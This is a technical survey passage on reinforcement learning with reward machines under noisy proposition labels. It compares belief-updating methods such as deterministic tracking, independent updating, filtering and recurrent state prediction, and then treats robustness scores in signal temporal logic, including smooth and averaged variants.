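The filter performed best at every nonzero flip rate, and its lead over deterministic tracking grew as noise increased. On the six-object task at 5% noise, deterministic tracking kept the correct state from start to finish in only 25% of episodes, but policies using the filter succeeded in 52%.

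Independent updating failed completely on the six-object task at 2% noise. Parac and Ardon attribute this to its flat prior, which does not treat visits to objects as rare and so spreads the belief over many states. On the other task, independent updating beat deterministic tracking at both higher noise levels, and it is unclear why it did not fail there too.

The test favoured the filter because the injected errors were independent, as its error model assumes, and because Parac and Ardon gave it the exact flip rate. In practice, they estimate the error rates by comparing the classifier's output with true labels on a sample of episodes. The method therefore still needs some true labels, and the estimates may become inaccurate if a new policy visits situations the sample did not cover.

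To see how much accurate rates matter, they repeated the six-object task with the filter's assumed flip rate set to half or twice the real value. The middle columns of the table below are calculated from the GeoGrid prior, assuming that the agent visits each object once and the classifier reports each visit correctly.

| True flip rate (%) | Assumed flip rate (%) | Probability that one reported visit is real | Belief in $u_A$ after six visits | Success (%) |
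|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 79 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 79 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 77 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 54 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 52 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0 |

Halving the assumed rate did no harm. Doubling it mattered little at 2% noise but reduced success to zero at 5%. Parac and Ardon explain that the belief became too diffuse to learn from, and the calculation is consistent with this. An agent that did everything right would end with a belief of only 0.03 in $u_A$, because the probabilities of six moderately doubtful reports multiply.

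### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

The experiments above used reward machines written by experts. Parac and colleagues use independent updating in a harder setting, where the agent must also learn the machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, draws ten possible label sequences from each episode's label probabilities. A logic-learning program called ILASP then searches for a small machine that accepts the sequences from successful episodes and rejects those from failed ones. ILASP can leave a sequence unexplained for a penalty, which is smaller for rare sequences, so one sensor error need not distort the machine. If the final beliefs differ too much from the known outcomes of episodes, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

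The policy receives the belief and the current observation, and trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Parac and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- a handcrafted, correct machine with the same belief update;
- ISA, an earlier method that learns a machine but treats the labels as correct;
- Recurrent PPO, which has no machine and relies on a neural network with memory.

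Three of the tasks take place in OfficeWorld and three in WaterWorld, where the agent moves continuously among twelve drifting balls and must touch certain colours. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required proposition was noisy, except in the task that needs coffee and mail in either order, where both of those sensors were noisy. A positive reading from a noisy sensor was correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8.

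| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the handcrafted machine, but learns more slowly | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Close to the handcrafted machine | Good without noise, even worse with it than on Coffee | Fails |
| Locations A, B, C, D | Succeeds at 1 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps | Good without noise, fails with it | Fails |
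| Red, green, blue | Close to the handcrafted machine | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches the handcrafted machine | Worse with noise | Succeeds, but learns more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Succeeds at every noise level | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

Prob-IRM thus learned usable machines from noisy labels, but these comparisons provide little evidence about the value of the belief itself. The handcrafted machine used the same belief update, so comparing against it tests only the quality of the learned machine. Recurrent PPO failed in OfficeWorld even with perfect labels, so noise was not the main reason. ISA may have failed under noise because it learned the wrong machine from noisy labels rather than because it tracked a single state. It failed on the four-colour task without noise because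 ILASP ran out of time. On the Coffee task, a cut-off of 0.7 also worked well, so the advantage of the belief there was avoiding the need to choose a cut-off.

With noise on all three Coffee sensors, Prob-IRM's learned machine outperformed the handcrafted one. Training stops an episode at its real end, or earlier if $u_A$ and $u_R$ together hold at least half of the belief. At a confidence of 0.8, a false "coffee" followed by a false "office" puts $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ on $u_A$ and stops the episode early. The learned machine moved belief towards $u_A$ more slowly, which prevented some of these false endings. A machine that encodes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to use with noisy labels and this belief update.

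Both machines produced mediocre results when trained linear classifiers replaced the artificial sensors. The learned machine performed only slightly worse than the handcrafted one, so knowing the correct machine did little to make up for poor labels.

Agents also did worse on longer tasks. With every sensor at a confidence of 0.8, they learned to visit up to three locations in order, but began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of error-free successful episodes for learning the machine. Independent updating may also contribute, because even when the sensors correctly report every stage once, the belief in $u_A$ is only about $0.8^3 = 0.51$ for three locations, 0.41 for four and 0.33 for five.

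## When classifier errors repeat: correlated mistakes and false confidence

A neural network gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so if the first answer is wrong, the repeats are wrong too and add no information. Independent belief updating still counts each repeat as new evidence, so the belief can climb towards certainty about an event that never happened.

Consecutive labels depend on each other for two reasons. The truth often persists, since a cell that holds a coffee machine at one step still holds it at the next. Errors also repeat when the detector sees the same or a similar scene again. An object that looks like a coffee machine can cause a false report on every visit, whereas errors from random sensor noise vary between visits. Independent updating ignores both kinds of dependence, and correcting for one can leave the other uncorrected.

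### Digging twice in the same cell

Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Gold Mining, a task in which a robot must bring gold to a depot. The four cells in the rightmost column hold gold, and the robot assigns each a 0.8 probability of holding gold. Two cells in the second column hold worthless pyrite, but the robot assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 of holding gold. A cell's contents never change, so either every dig there yields gold or none does.

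If the robot digs $k$ times in the 0.3 cell, independent updating moves 30% of the remaining "no gold" probability to "gold" at each dig, so the robot's belief that it has gold rises to $1-0.7^k$. Given what the robot knows, the correct belief stays at 0.3, because it depends on a single unknown fact about the cell.

| Digs in the same cell | Belief in having gold, 0.3 cell | Belief in having gold, 0.6 cell |
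|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

After two digs in the 0.6 cell, the belief is higher than after one dig in a cell that really holds gold. The same arithmetic is correct for digs in different cells if their contents are independent, so one dig in each of two gold cells justifies a belief of $1-0.2^2 = 0.96$.

The belief can also grow without any positive report. In the OfficeWorld example from Parac and colleagues, the probability of coffee is 0.0002 after a negative reading from an accurate sensor. If the agent stands still in an empty cell, independent updating counts this probability as a new chance of coffee at every step. The belief reaches $1-0.9998^{500} \approx 0.1$ after 500 steps and one half after about 3,500. This increase is unjustified, because 500 negative readings would practically rule out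 a coffee machine in that cell if the sensor's errors were independent, and the probability would stay at 0.0002 if the same error recurred every time.

### Where repetition makes the formulas too pessimistic

The horizon formulas for "eventually" and "always" assume that errors are independent at every step, so they overstate the risk when an episode contains only a few distinct scenes. Suppose that 100 steps divide equally into $n$ scenes and the detector's output never changes within a scene. The probability of falsely satisfying "eventually $p$" is then $1-(1-\text{FPR})^n$, where the exponent is the number of scenes instead of the number of steps. The table uses the usual true-positive rate of 0.95 and false-positive rate of 0.01.

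| Scenes in 100 steps | $Fp$ falsely satisfied | Same, two reports in a row required | Same, three in a row required | $Gp$ falsely violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (independent errors) | 0.634 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.642 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

In every row, the detector averages one false report per 100 steps when $p$ never holds. Repetition concentrates these reports in fewer episodes, so more episodes have none.

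Correlated errors also make the filter that requires several detections in a row ineffective. With ten scenes, the risk of false satisfaction stays at 0.096 even when the filter requires three detections, roughly a thousand times the risk with independent errors. Retrying doesn't help either if the detector repeats its answer, since the probability of a miss at the coffee machine stays at 0.05 after a second reading.

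These figures also hold only if the agent does not choose its scenes according to the detector's mistakes. In Gold Mining, the misjudged cells are in the same place in every episode, so a learning agent can find them and return to them.

### The underlying decision problem

Li and colleagues analyse what an agent can achieve when it receives true rewards in training but never sees the true labels. The agent acts on its history $h_t$ of observations and actions, and on the output of an abstraction model. The model can be any function of the history that estimates useful features, such as propositions, their probabilities or the machine's state.

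They prove that the problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. The state is the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state, which changes according to

$$P'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) = u'] .$$

Equivalence here means that every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that acts identically on the same history and earns the same expected return. The proof relies on the abstraction model's output depending only on the history, so a policy that has the history can reproduce that output.

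When training uses the true rewards, the choice of classifier does not affect which behaviour is optimal. A better classifier only makes that behaviour easier to learn. This no longer holds if the classifier's labels determine the reward.

Li and colleagues also ask whether seeing the true labels would change the optimal behaviour. It can in a partially observable environment, but not in a fully observable one, where the history already determines the labels. In their example, the environment is permanently in one of two equally likely hidden states, which produce the same observation. The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step where its action matches the state. Without labels it can only guess, but the true label for a proposition that holds in only one of the states would reveal which state it is in.

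### Which methods can represent the correct belief

Li and colleagues call an inference method consistent if some abstraction model lets it produce the correct belief, $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$, for every history. They compare deterministic tracking and independent updating with temporal dependency modelling, in which the abstraction model predicts the distribution over machine states directly from the whole history. In practice, this model is usually a recurrent neural network.

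| Method | Output of the abstraction model | Consistent if fully observable | Consistent if partially observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tracking | One label | Yes | No |
| Independent updating | A probability for each label | Yes | No |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A probability for each machine state | Yes | Yes |

The counterexamples again use two equally likely, permanent hidden states. Proposition $A$ holds in only one of them, and the machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when $A$ holds and then stays there. After an uninformative observation, the correct belief is 0.5 on each machine state. Deterministic tracking cannot represent this belief because it always puts all the probability on one state.

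Independent updating can express it, but fails if the next observation reveals that $A$ is false. Since the hidden state never changes, $A$ was never true, so the correct belief now assigns probability 1 to $u_0$. But no transition leads out of $u_1$, so independent updating leaves a probability of at least 0.5 on $u_1$.

The filter that Parac and Ardon use solves only part of this problem. With a prior probability for $A$ of 0.5 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$, it correctly returns all the belief to $u_0$ when an observation shows that $A$ is false. If the second observation is uninformative instead, the filter raises the belief in $u_1$ to 0.75, although the correct value is still 0.5. This happens because, with this prior, the filter treats each step in $u_0$ as a new chance for $A$ to hold.

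Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it may appear. The "yes" entries for full observability assume a perfect labeller. Gold Mining is fully observable, since the robot always observes its position and the ore never moves, yet both older methods fail there because the labeller is imperfect. Temporal dependency modelling is consistent almost by definition, because its ideal abstraction model is the correct belief, so all the difficulty lies in training that model.

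### Results in four environments

Li and colleagues trained agents in Gold Mining and three harder environments, with eight runs per method. Traffic Light and Kitchen are grid worlds with image observations and limited views. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name and then enter a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

For the three harder environments, they trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes from a random policy, with true labels and true machine states. In Gold Mining, they used the fixed probabilities above and implemented temporal dependency modelling as a handwritten rule that updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell.

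| Environment | Deterministic tracking | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs in the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders outside and does not finish | Enters and does the chores |
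| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

Agents using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with true labels and reached a similar final return in all four environments. Agents that had a memory but did not use the reward machine made little progress in any environment.

In Traffic Light, the car collects a package and returns home, and it receives the penalty for running a red light only at the end. The car cannot see the light while reversing. Because the light is red less than half the time, deterministic tracking always records "no violation" when the car reverses through the crossing. Independent updating records the probability of a violation instead, and the agent learns to face the light. The independence assumption is fairly reasonable here because the light keeps changing, so two crossings some time apart are nearly separate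 chances of a violation.

Kitchen has the opposite structure. Each of three chores starts out done with probability 1/3, and the robot cannot see them until it enters. While the robot stays outside, independent updating assigns each chore a probability of $1-(2/3)^t$ of being done after $t$ steps. The believed probability that all three are done rises from a correct 0.04 at the first step to 0.65 after five steps and 0.95 after ten. Deterministic tracking succeeds by luck because it rounds each 1/3 down to "not done", which gives the robot a reason to go in.

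The formula and the observed behaviour fit only a machine that keeps a chore on record as done after a label has marked it done. Li and colleagues' description of the task suggests a machine that resets its state from each new label, but then the probability would stay at 1/3.

They say the agent fails because it is almost sure the chores are done and so has no incentive to enter. This explanation is incomplete because the agents trained on true rewards. Leaving without entering would earn the reward of 1 in only one episode in 27. Entering and doing the necessary chores would earn about 0.85 on average, after a penalty of 0.05 for opening the door and another 0.05 for each chore. Another plausible reason is that the agent's belief that the chores are done is already near 1 before any work begins, so it cannot rise much when the agent makes real progress.

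An agent can sometimes learn a good policy without an accurate belief. Temporal dependency modelling gave the most accurate beliefs in every environment when tested on 100 episodes from a random policy, yet all three methods learned the task in Colour Matching. The uncertainty in that environment arises mainly when the car is at the edge of a pillar's detection range, and a trained agent can drive closer.

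Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a labeller on the Traffic Light test episodes, without training it for the task. Deterministic tracking and independent updating were nearly as accurate with its labels as with the custom classifier's. Li and colleagues did not train policies on GPT-4o's labels, so this result does not show whether an agent would learn to exploit its repeated mistakes.

### How large the errors have to be

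In an earlier workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the errors in Gold Mining. A parameter $\epsilon$ scales the gap between the true answer for each cell and the robot's estimate, with perfect estimates at $\epsilon = 0$ and the full error at $\epsilon = 1$. They used two versions, one with errors spread fairly evenly over the cells and one with a false positive on a single cell.

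Deterministic tracking did well while errors were small but failed whenever an error crossed the 0.5 cut-off. Independent updating performed poorly overall, usually because the agent dug repeatedly in one cell. The version that accounted for repeated digs giving the same result was much more robust.

The scale explains why the two older methods fail so differently on the 0.6 pyrite cell. The cell's estimated probability of being gold is $0.6\epsilon$, so deterministic tracking mistakes it for gold only once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.83. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the estimate is 0.06, but independent updating raises the belief in having gold to 0.9 after 37 digs. In this experiment each move carried a penalty of 0.05 and digging carried none, so an agent could inflate its belief at no loss except time.

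### Updating only on the first visit

The handwritten rule from Gold Mining stops repeated readings of a cell from accumulating by ignoring all but the first. It needs no further training data, but the agent must recognise cells it has already visited. Li and colleagues point out that the rule does not scale to infinite state spaces, where the true labels of many similar states may be linked. Two camera images of the same object are rarely identical, so a rule that looks for exact repeats would miss most of them.

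A rule that counts only the first reading discards useful information. When errors vary between readings, later readings can correct the first. Later readings also matter when the truth changes, because the first may no longer be correct. In Traffic Light, a rule that counted only the first crossing would miss a violation at the second crossing.

### Remembering what each place contains

An agent that keeps a belief about each location can use later readings without treating the same fact as new each time. Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020), in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, maintain probabilities for the propositions and update them as measurements arrive. Their planner accounts for this uncertainty and gives a probabilistic guarantee of completing the task. Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, in *Perception-Based Temporal Logic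 Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, plan for several robots over a map of fixed landmarks whose positions and types are uncertain.

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, apply the idea to reward machines and keep the location beliefs from one episode to the next. Written as odds, the belief that a cell has property $p$ after $N_T$ positive and $N_F$ negative readings is

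$$\frac{P(p)}{P(\neg p)} = \frac{P_0(p)}{P_0(\neg p)} \left(\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\right)^{N_T} \left(\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}\right)^{N_F} ,$$

where $P_0$ is the prior. The order of the readings does not matter. The algorithm labels each cell with every proposition whose probability is at least 0.5 and then tracks the machine deterministically. If the beliefs change enough, it discards the learned machine and action values and starts again.

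For a coffee detector with the usual rates and a prior of 2/108, one positive reading gives a probability of 0.64. A second reading lowers it to 0.08 if negative and raises it to 0.994 if positive. This calculation treats the truth as fixed, which solves the Gold Mining problem, but it still assumes that errors are independent. If the second positive merely repeats the mistake behind the first, 0.994 is false confidence and the correct probability is still 0.64.

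A detector that is good on average can therefore put a permanent error on the map. With these rates, the belief for an empty cell drifts towards "coffee" if the detector wrongly reports coffee in more than about 40% of its readings there. This can happen at a few cells even if the false-positive rate over the whole map is 1%.

One permanent error can make the task impossible to express. Verginis and colleagues give the example of a ten-cell office in which the map marks one safe cell as an obstacle. A safe route through that cell and a failed route over a real obstacle can then both produce the labels "coffee", nothing, "obstacle", "office". Only the safe route earns the reward, so no reward machine that uses these labels can reproduce the true rewards. Other mistakes are harmless, such as confusing coffee with water when the task accepts either.

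Verginis and colleagues ran experiments on 75 house floor plans, where the task was to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. With four different sensor models, the median run converged after 40,000 to 49,000 training steps. Without belief updates, it took about 190,000 steps, even after they had excluded 12 plans on which learning the reward machine took too long. In OfficeWorld, a sensor that was always wrong worked as well as a perfect one, because the algorithm took into account that it was always wrong.

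Learning succeeded even when the sensors' true-positive and false-positive rates both lay between 0.4 and 0.6, because independent errors average out. If a sensor reports a proposition 60% of the time when it holds and 40% when it does not, a majority vote over 100 readings is right about 97% of the time. The simulated readings were random draws from the same sensor model that the algorithm used, so the experiments did not test repeated mistakes. Verginis and colleagues leave mismatched sensor models and changing truth values to future work.

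They also prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy, but only if the labels eventually become correct and episodes are extremely long. For a four-state machine on a 108-cell grid, the required length exceeds $10^{33}$ steps, while their OfficeWorld episodes had at most 2,000.

Location beliefs work well for coffee machines, rooms and ore, but much less well for pedestrians and traffic lights, because what the agent learned about them may be false a moment later.

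### Allowing for repeated reports from a vision-language model

Parac and Ardon's filter applies the same error rates at every step, so it counts two identical reports in a row as two separate pieces of evidence.

To account for repetition, suppose that each report copies the previous one with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise a fresh draw. In the drawer lock example, one report of "unlocked" gives a probability of 0.32 that the drawer is unlocked. How much a second report changes that probability depends heavily on $\rho$.

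| Probability of copying, $\rho$ | Probability of "unlocked" after two such reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32 |

Even occasional copying makes the second report much less informative. One could estimate $\rho$ from the same labelled episodes as the error rates, but a single value would not distinguish a persistent error from a brief one.

The filter's good results on most of the OGBench-Scene tasks suggest that it can tolerate some repeated errors, because the trained classifier's mistakes there probably persisted across neighbouring frames.

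### Predicting the machine's state from the history

A recurrent network trained on true machine states can learn both kinds of dependence without anyone specifying them. Li and colleagues (2022) train such a network to minimise the average of $-\log g(u_t \mid h_t)$, where $g(u_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the network assigns to the true machine state. The correct belief minimises this quantity, so a sufficiently large network with enough data would learn that waiting outside the kitchen does not clean anything.

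A network that predicts a reward machine's state needs labelled data for its specific task. A detector for "coffee" works with any machine that mentions coffee, but a network trained to predict the state of the Coffee machine is useless for a different task. A designer who has episodes with true labels at every step can run a new machine on them to get its true states, but must still retrain the network. Training on single labelled images would not be enough, because they don't show how errors repeat over time.

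The training episodes must also resemble what the agent will encounter. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the abstraction models on episodes from the current policy, which required true labels throughout. They did this to show that partial observability causes problems even with practically unlimited data, but it also made the test conditions more favourable than those in most deployments. They warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn. In long ordered tasks, a random policy may almost never reach the final stages.

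## Graded satisfaction scores: how margins change the spread of error

A yes-or-no label treats a robot that stops one centimetre short of its goal the same as one that stops ten metres short. Signal temporal logic (STL) distinguishes the two. Its atomic propositions are inequalities over real-valued signals such as position or speed, and each returns a margin that is positive when the inequality holds and negative when it fails. The formula combines these margins into one robustness score for the whole trace, so a small sensor error shifts the score slightly instead of flipping a label. Large or random errors still distort the score, and a classifier's confidence is not a margin in the same sense.

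### How the score works

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) considers a signal that barely meets the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". A little bounded noise makes it fail, so the paper scores a signal by how much disturbance it can tolerate before the verdict changes. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) gives the version for STL, where a predicate has the form $f(x) \ge 0$ and its margin is $f(x)$. The rules for computing a formula's margin on a finite trace are as follows.

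| Formula | Score at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| $f(x) \ge 0$ | $f(x_i)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | minus the score of $\varphi$ at $i$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | the smaller of the two scores at $i$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | the larger of the two scores at $i$ |
| $G\varphi$ | the smallest score of $\varphi$ from $i$ to the last step |
| $F\varphi$ | the largest score of $\varphi$ from $i$ to the last step |
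| $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ | the largest value, over steps $j \ge i$, of the smaller of $\psi$'s score at $j$ and $\varphi$'s lowest score before $j$ |

STL formulas usually attach a time window to each temporal operator, and the minimum or maximum covers only the steps in that window. A trace satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. If the score is exactly zero, the trace could do either.

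In the Coffee task, "at the coffee machine" could become "0.5 minus the distance to it in cells is at least zero", with a similar predicate for the office and the reverse for decorations. Suppose the agent gets no closer than three cells to the coffee machine, then enters the office, and stays at least two cells from every decoration throughout. The margins are −2.5 for coffee, 0.5 for the office and at least 1.5 for avoiding decorations. The whole formula scores −2.5, the same as the coffee margin, which also identifies the part of the task that went wrong.

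### Errors with a known limit

If every reported margin is within $e$ of the true margin, the reported score is within $e$ of the true score. The proof goes through the formula from the inside out. Negation changes the sign of an error but not its size. For a minimum, suppose each reported value $\hat x_i$ satisfies $x_i - e \le \hat x_i \le x_i + e$. The truly smallest term reads at most $e$ too high, so the reported minimum is at most $\min x_i + e$. Every other term is at least $\min x_i$ and reads at most $e$ too low, so

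$$\min_i x_i - e \;\le\; \min_i \hat x_i \;\le\; \min_i x_i + e .$$

The same argument works for a maximum, so it also covers "always", "eventually" and "until", which consist only of minima and maxima. The proof doesn't depend on the number of terms, so the bound is the same for any number of time steps.

If a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and its closest approach is 0.51 metres, its true score is the margin of 0.01. If its range finder errs by up to 0.02 metres, the reported score lies between −0.01 and 0.03. With yes-or-no labels, this error can get a safe episode labelled a violation and change the reward from 1 to 0. With graded scores, the sign can still flip, but a reward equal to the score changes by at most 0.02. A designer who needs a firm verdict can count only reported scores above 0.02 as satisfaction and only those below −0.02 as violation.

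This safeguard is sometimes stricter than necessary. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a constant signal at 0 that must always lie in the interval from −1 to 2 or in the interval from −2 to 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction and still lie in at least one interval, but the score is only 1, because each interval alone gives a margin of 1. They prove that the score of a satisfied formula equals the true tolerance if the formula uses only "and" and "always", with negation applied only to propositions.

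An agent often needs a score before the episode ends. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a robustness interval, which contains the final score while the rest of the signal is unknown. For "eventually", the lower end is the largest margin so far. If each margin is off by at most $e$, extending the interval by $e$ at both ends keeps the true score inside it.

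The bound covers errors in a signal's value but not in its timing. A detector that responds one step late can turn a success just before a deadline into a failure, even if the score was high. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far the changes between true and false can shift, all earlier or all later, without altering the verdict. It works on yes-or-no signals, so a designer could apply it directly to a classifier's labels. It does not protect against a false report in the middle of an otherwise quiet episode.

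### Random errors

Sensor noise often has no fixed limit, and any limit it does have may be too wide to be useful. The minimum and maximum then introduce a bias, because a maximum tends to select a reading that is too high and a minimum tends to select one that is too low.

Suppose the true margin is the same at every step and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The table gives the average error of the score, measured in standard deviations of a single reading.

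| Steps | Average error for "eventually" | Average error for "always" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.54 | −1.54 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −2.51 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | −3.24 |

The bias grows slowly with the horizon, but it can be larger than the margin. If an agent waits 0.2 metres outside its goal for 100 steps and its sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the true score of "eventually at the goal" is −0.2 and the average reported score is about +0.05. The reported score is positive in 90% of such episodes.

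Yes-or-no labels give the same 90% false-acceptance rate. Each reading has a 2.3% chance of falling on the wrong side of the boundary, and over 100 steps the chance of at least one false label is 90%. The rates match because a maximum is positive exactly when at least one of its terms is. A score reduced to its sign therefore has the same false-acceptance rate as labels from the same sensor.

A graded score lets the designer require more than a positive value. Requiring a reported margin of 0.2 metres cuts false acceptance in this example from 90% to about 0.3%. However, an agent that is actually 0.2 metres inside the goal for a single step then passes only about half the time.

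Three things can reduce the bias. It almost disappears when one step's true margin is at least five standard deviations above all the others, because noise then rarely changes which step is the maximum. Repeated errors also reduce it: if the error stays fixed within each of ten scenes, the average bias for "eventually" is +1.54 instead of +2.51. In "always eventually", the two operators bias the score in opposite directions, and the median error for ten separate windows of ten steps is about +0.7 standard deviations.

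### When a classifier supplies the margin

Many propositions have no natural distance, so a designer might convert a classifier's probability $p$ into a score between −1 and 1, such as $2p-1$. Suppose an episode visits 100 empty cells, and the coffee detector outputs $p = 0.05$ on the first 99 but wrongly outputs 0.99 on the last. "Eventually coffee" then scores 0.98. An episode that reaches coffee with a detector output of only 0.7 scores 0.4, so the failed episode scores higher. If the correct score for an empty cell is −1, the false output is off by 1.98 on a scale 2 wide, and the bounded-error result provides no useful protection.

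Unlike a classifier's confidence, a physical margin describes how much the signal must change before the proposition's truth value changes. A network can be 99% confident about an image and give a different answer after a small change in lighting. The scale of confidence scores is also arbitrary. If a designer uses log-odds instead of probabilities, doubling all of a network's log-odds doubles its scores without making any answer more accurate. Taking the minimum of a distance in metres and a log-odds score can then select one of them merely because of its units.

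Calibration makes confidence values from different detectors easier to compare. A classifier is calibrated if the proposition is true in 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence, and likewise for other confidence values. But even a calibrated classifier's 90% reports are wrong one time in ten, and a classifier calibrated on one set of episodes can be miscalibrated on another. For example, the accurate coffee sensor's reports from earlier are 65% reliable for an agent wandering over the whole map and 96% reliable on the short successful route.

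The maximum of calibrated per-step probabilities is only a lower bound on the probability of "eventually", not a calibrated estimate of it. If an event has an independent 5% chance of occurring at each of 100 steps, the maximum is 0.05, but the probability of at least one occurrence is 0.994. Similarly, the minimum is only an upper bound on the probability of "always".

Several recent methods avoid these problems by computing margins from the system's state. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) define predicates as functions of that state. Their guarantees do not automatically carry over to predicates that a network has to recognise in an image.

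### Smooth scores

A minimum or maximum responds to only one term at a time, which makes it awkward for algorithms that improve a policy by following gradients. A common replacement for the maximum of $n$ values is the log-sum-exp function

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i} ,$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives a closer approximation. The corresponding minimum applies the function to the negated values and negates the result. As *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) sets out, the smooth maximum lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus $(\ln n)/\beta$.

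That excess can make a failed episode look successful even without sensor error. With $\beta = 10$ and 100 steps that all have a margin of −0.3, the smooth score for "eventually" is about +0.16. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) point out in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that this score is therefore not sound, meaning that a positive score does not prove satisfaction. The smooth minimum does not have this problem because it never exceeds the true minimum.

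The approximation error grows when operators are nested. According to *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), each layer of maxima can add up to $(\ln n)/\beta$ and each layer of minima can subtract as much, where $n$ is the number of terms in that layer. For "at each of 100 steps, $p$ holds within a window of ten steps", with $\beta = 10$, the smooth score can be up to 0.23 too high or 0.46 too low. Unlike the error bound for exact minima and maxima, this bound grows with the horizon, though only logarithmically.

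Subtracting the largest possible excess makes the score sound again. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) does this for a two-part "or" by subtracting $(\ln 2)/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ corresponds to $\beta$. For $n$ parts, the correction is $(\ln n)/\beta$.

Gilpin and colleagues keep the log-sum-exp minimum but replace the maximum with a weighted average,

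$$\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{k x_i}}{\sum_i e^{k x_i}} ,$$

which gives the larger values more weight. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this score is sound too, and it approaches the exact score as the parameters grow. Formulas must first be rewritten so that "not" applies only to predicates, because negating an underestimate produces an overestimate.

The two smooth maxima respond differently to errors in the margins. If every margin changes by at most $e$, a log-sum-exp score also changes by at most $e$. The weighted average can change by more, even though it is sound when the margins are exact, because raising one of the lower terms can lower the result. Suppose $k = 1$ and there are 100 steps, one of which has a margin 4.6 above the others. If that margin is measured too high by a small $e$ and the others too low by $e$, the score changes by about $2.3e$.

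Training often starts with a rough approximation and sharpens it later, which *STLCG++* (2025) describes as common practice in deep learning. The paper treats the importance of soundness as dependent on the application. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a sound smooth score to train controllers, but excludes "or", "until" and nested temporal operators from its formulas.

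### Averages and products

The exact score for "eventually" depends on one step, so a brief spike can score as highly as a long stay at the goal. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, count every step instead. They scale signals to lie between −1 and 1 and use one formula for satisfied traces and another for violated ones. If "eventually" is satisfied, its score is the sum of the positive margins divided by the total number of steps. If every margin $\eta_i$ is zero or negative, the score is

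$$1 - \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} (1-\eta_i)\Big)^{1/N} .$$

"Always" uses the mirror image of these rules. The result is sound because it has the same sign as the exact score whenever the exact score is nonzero. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proves the same property for a continuous-time version.

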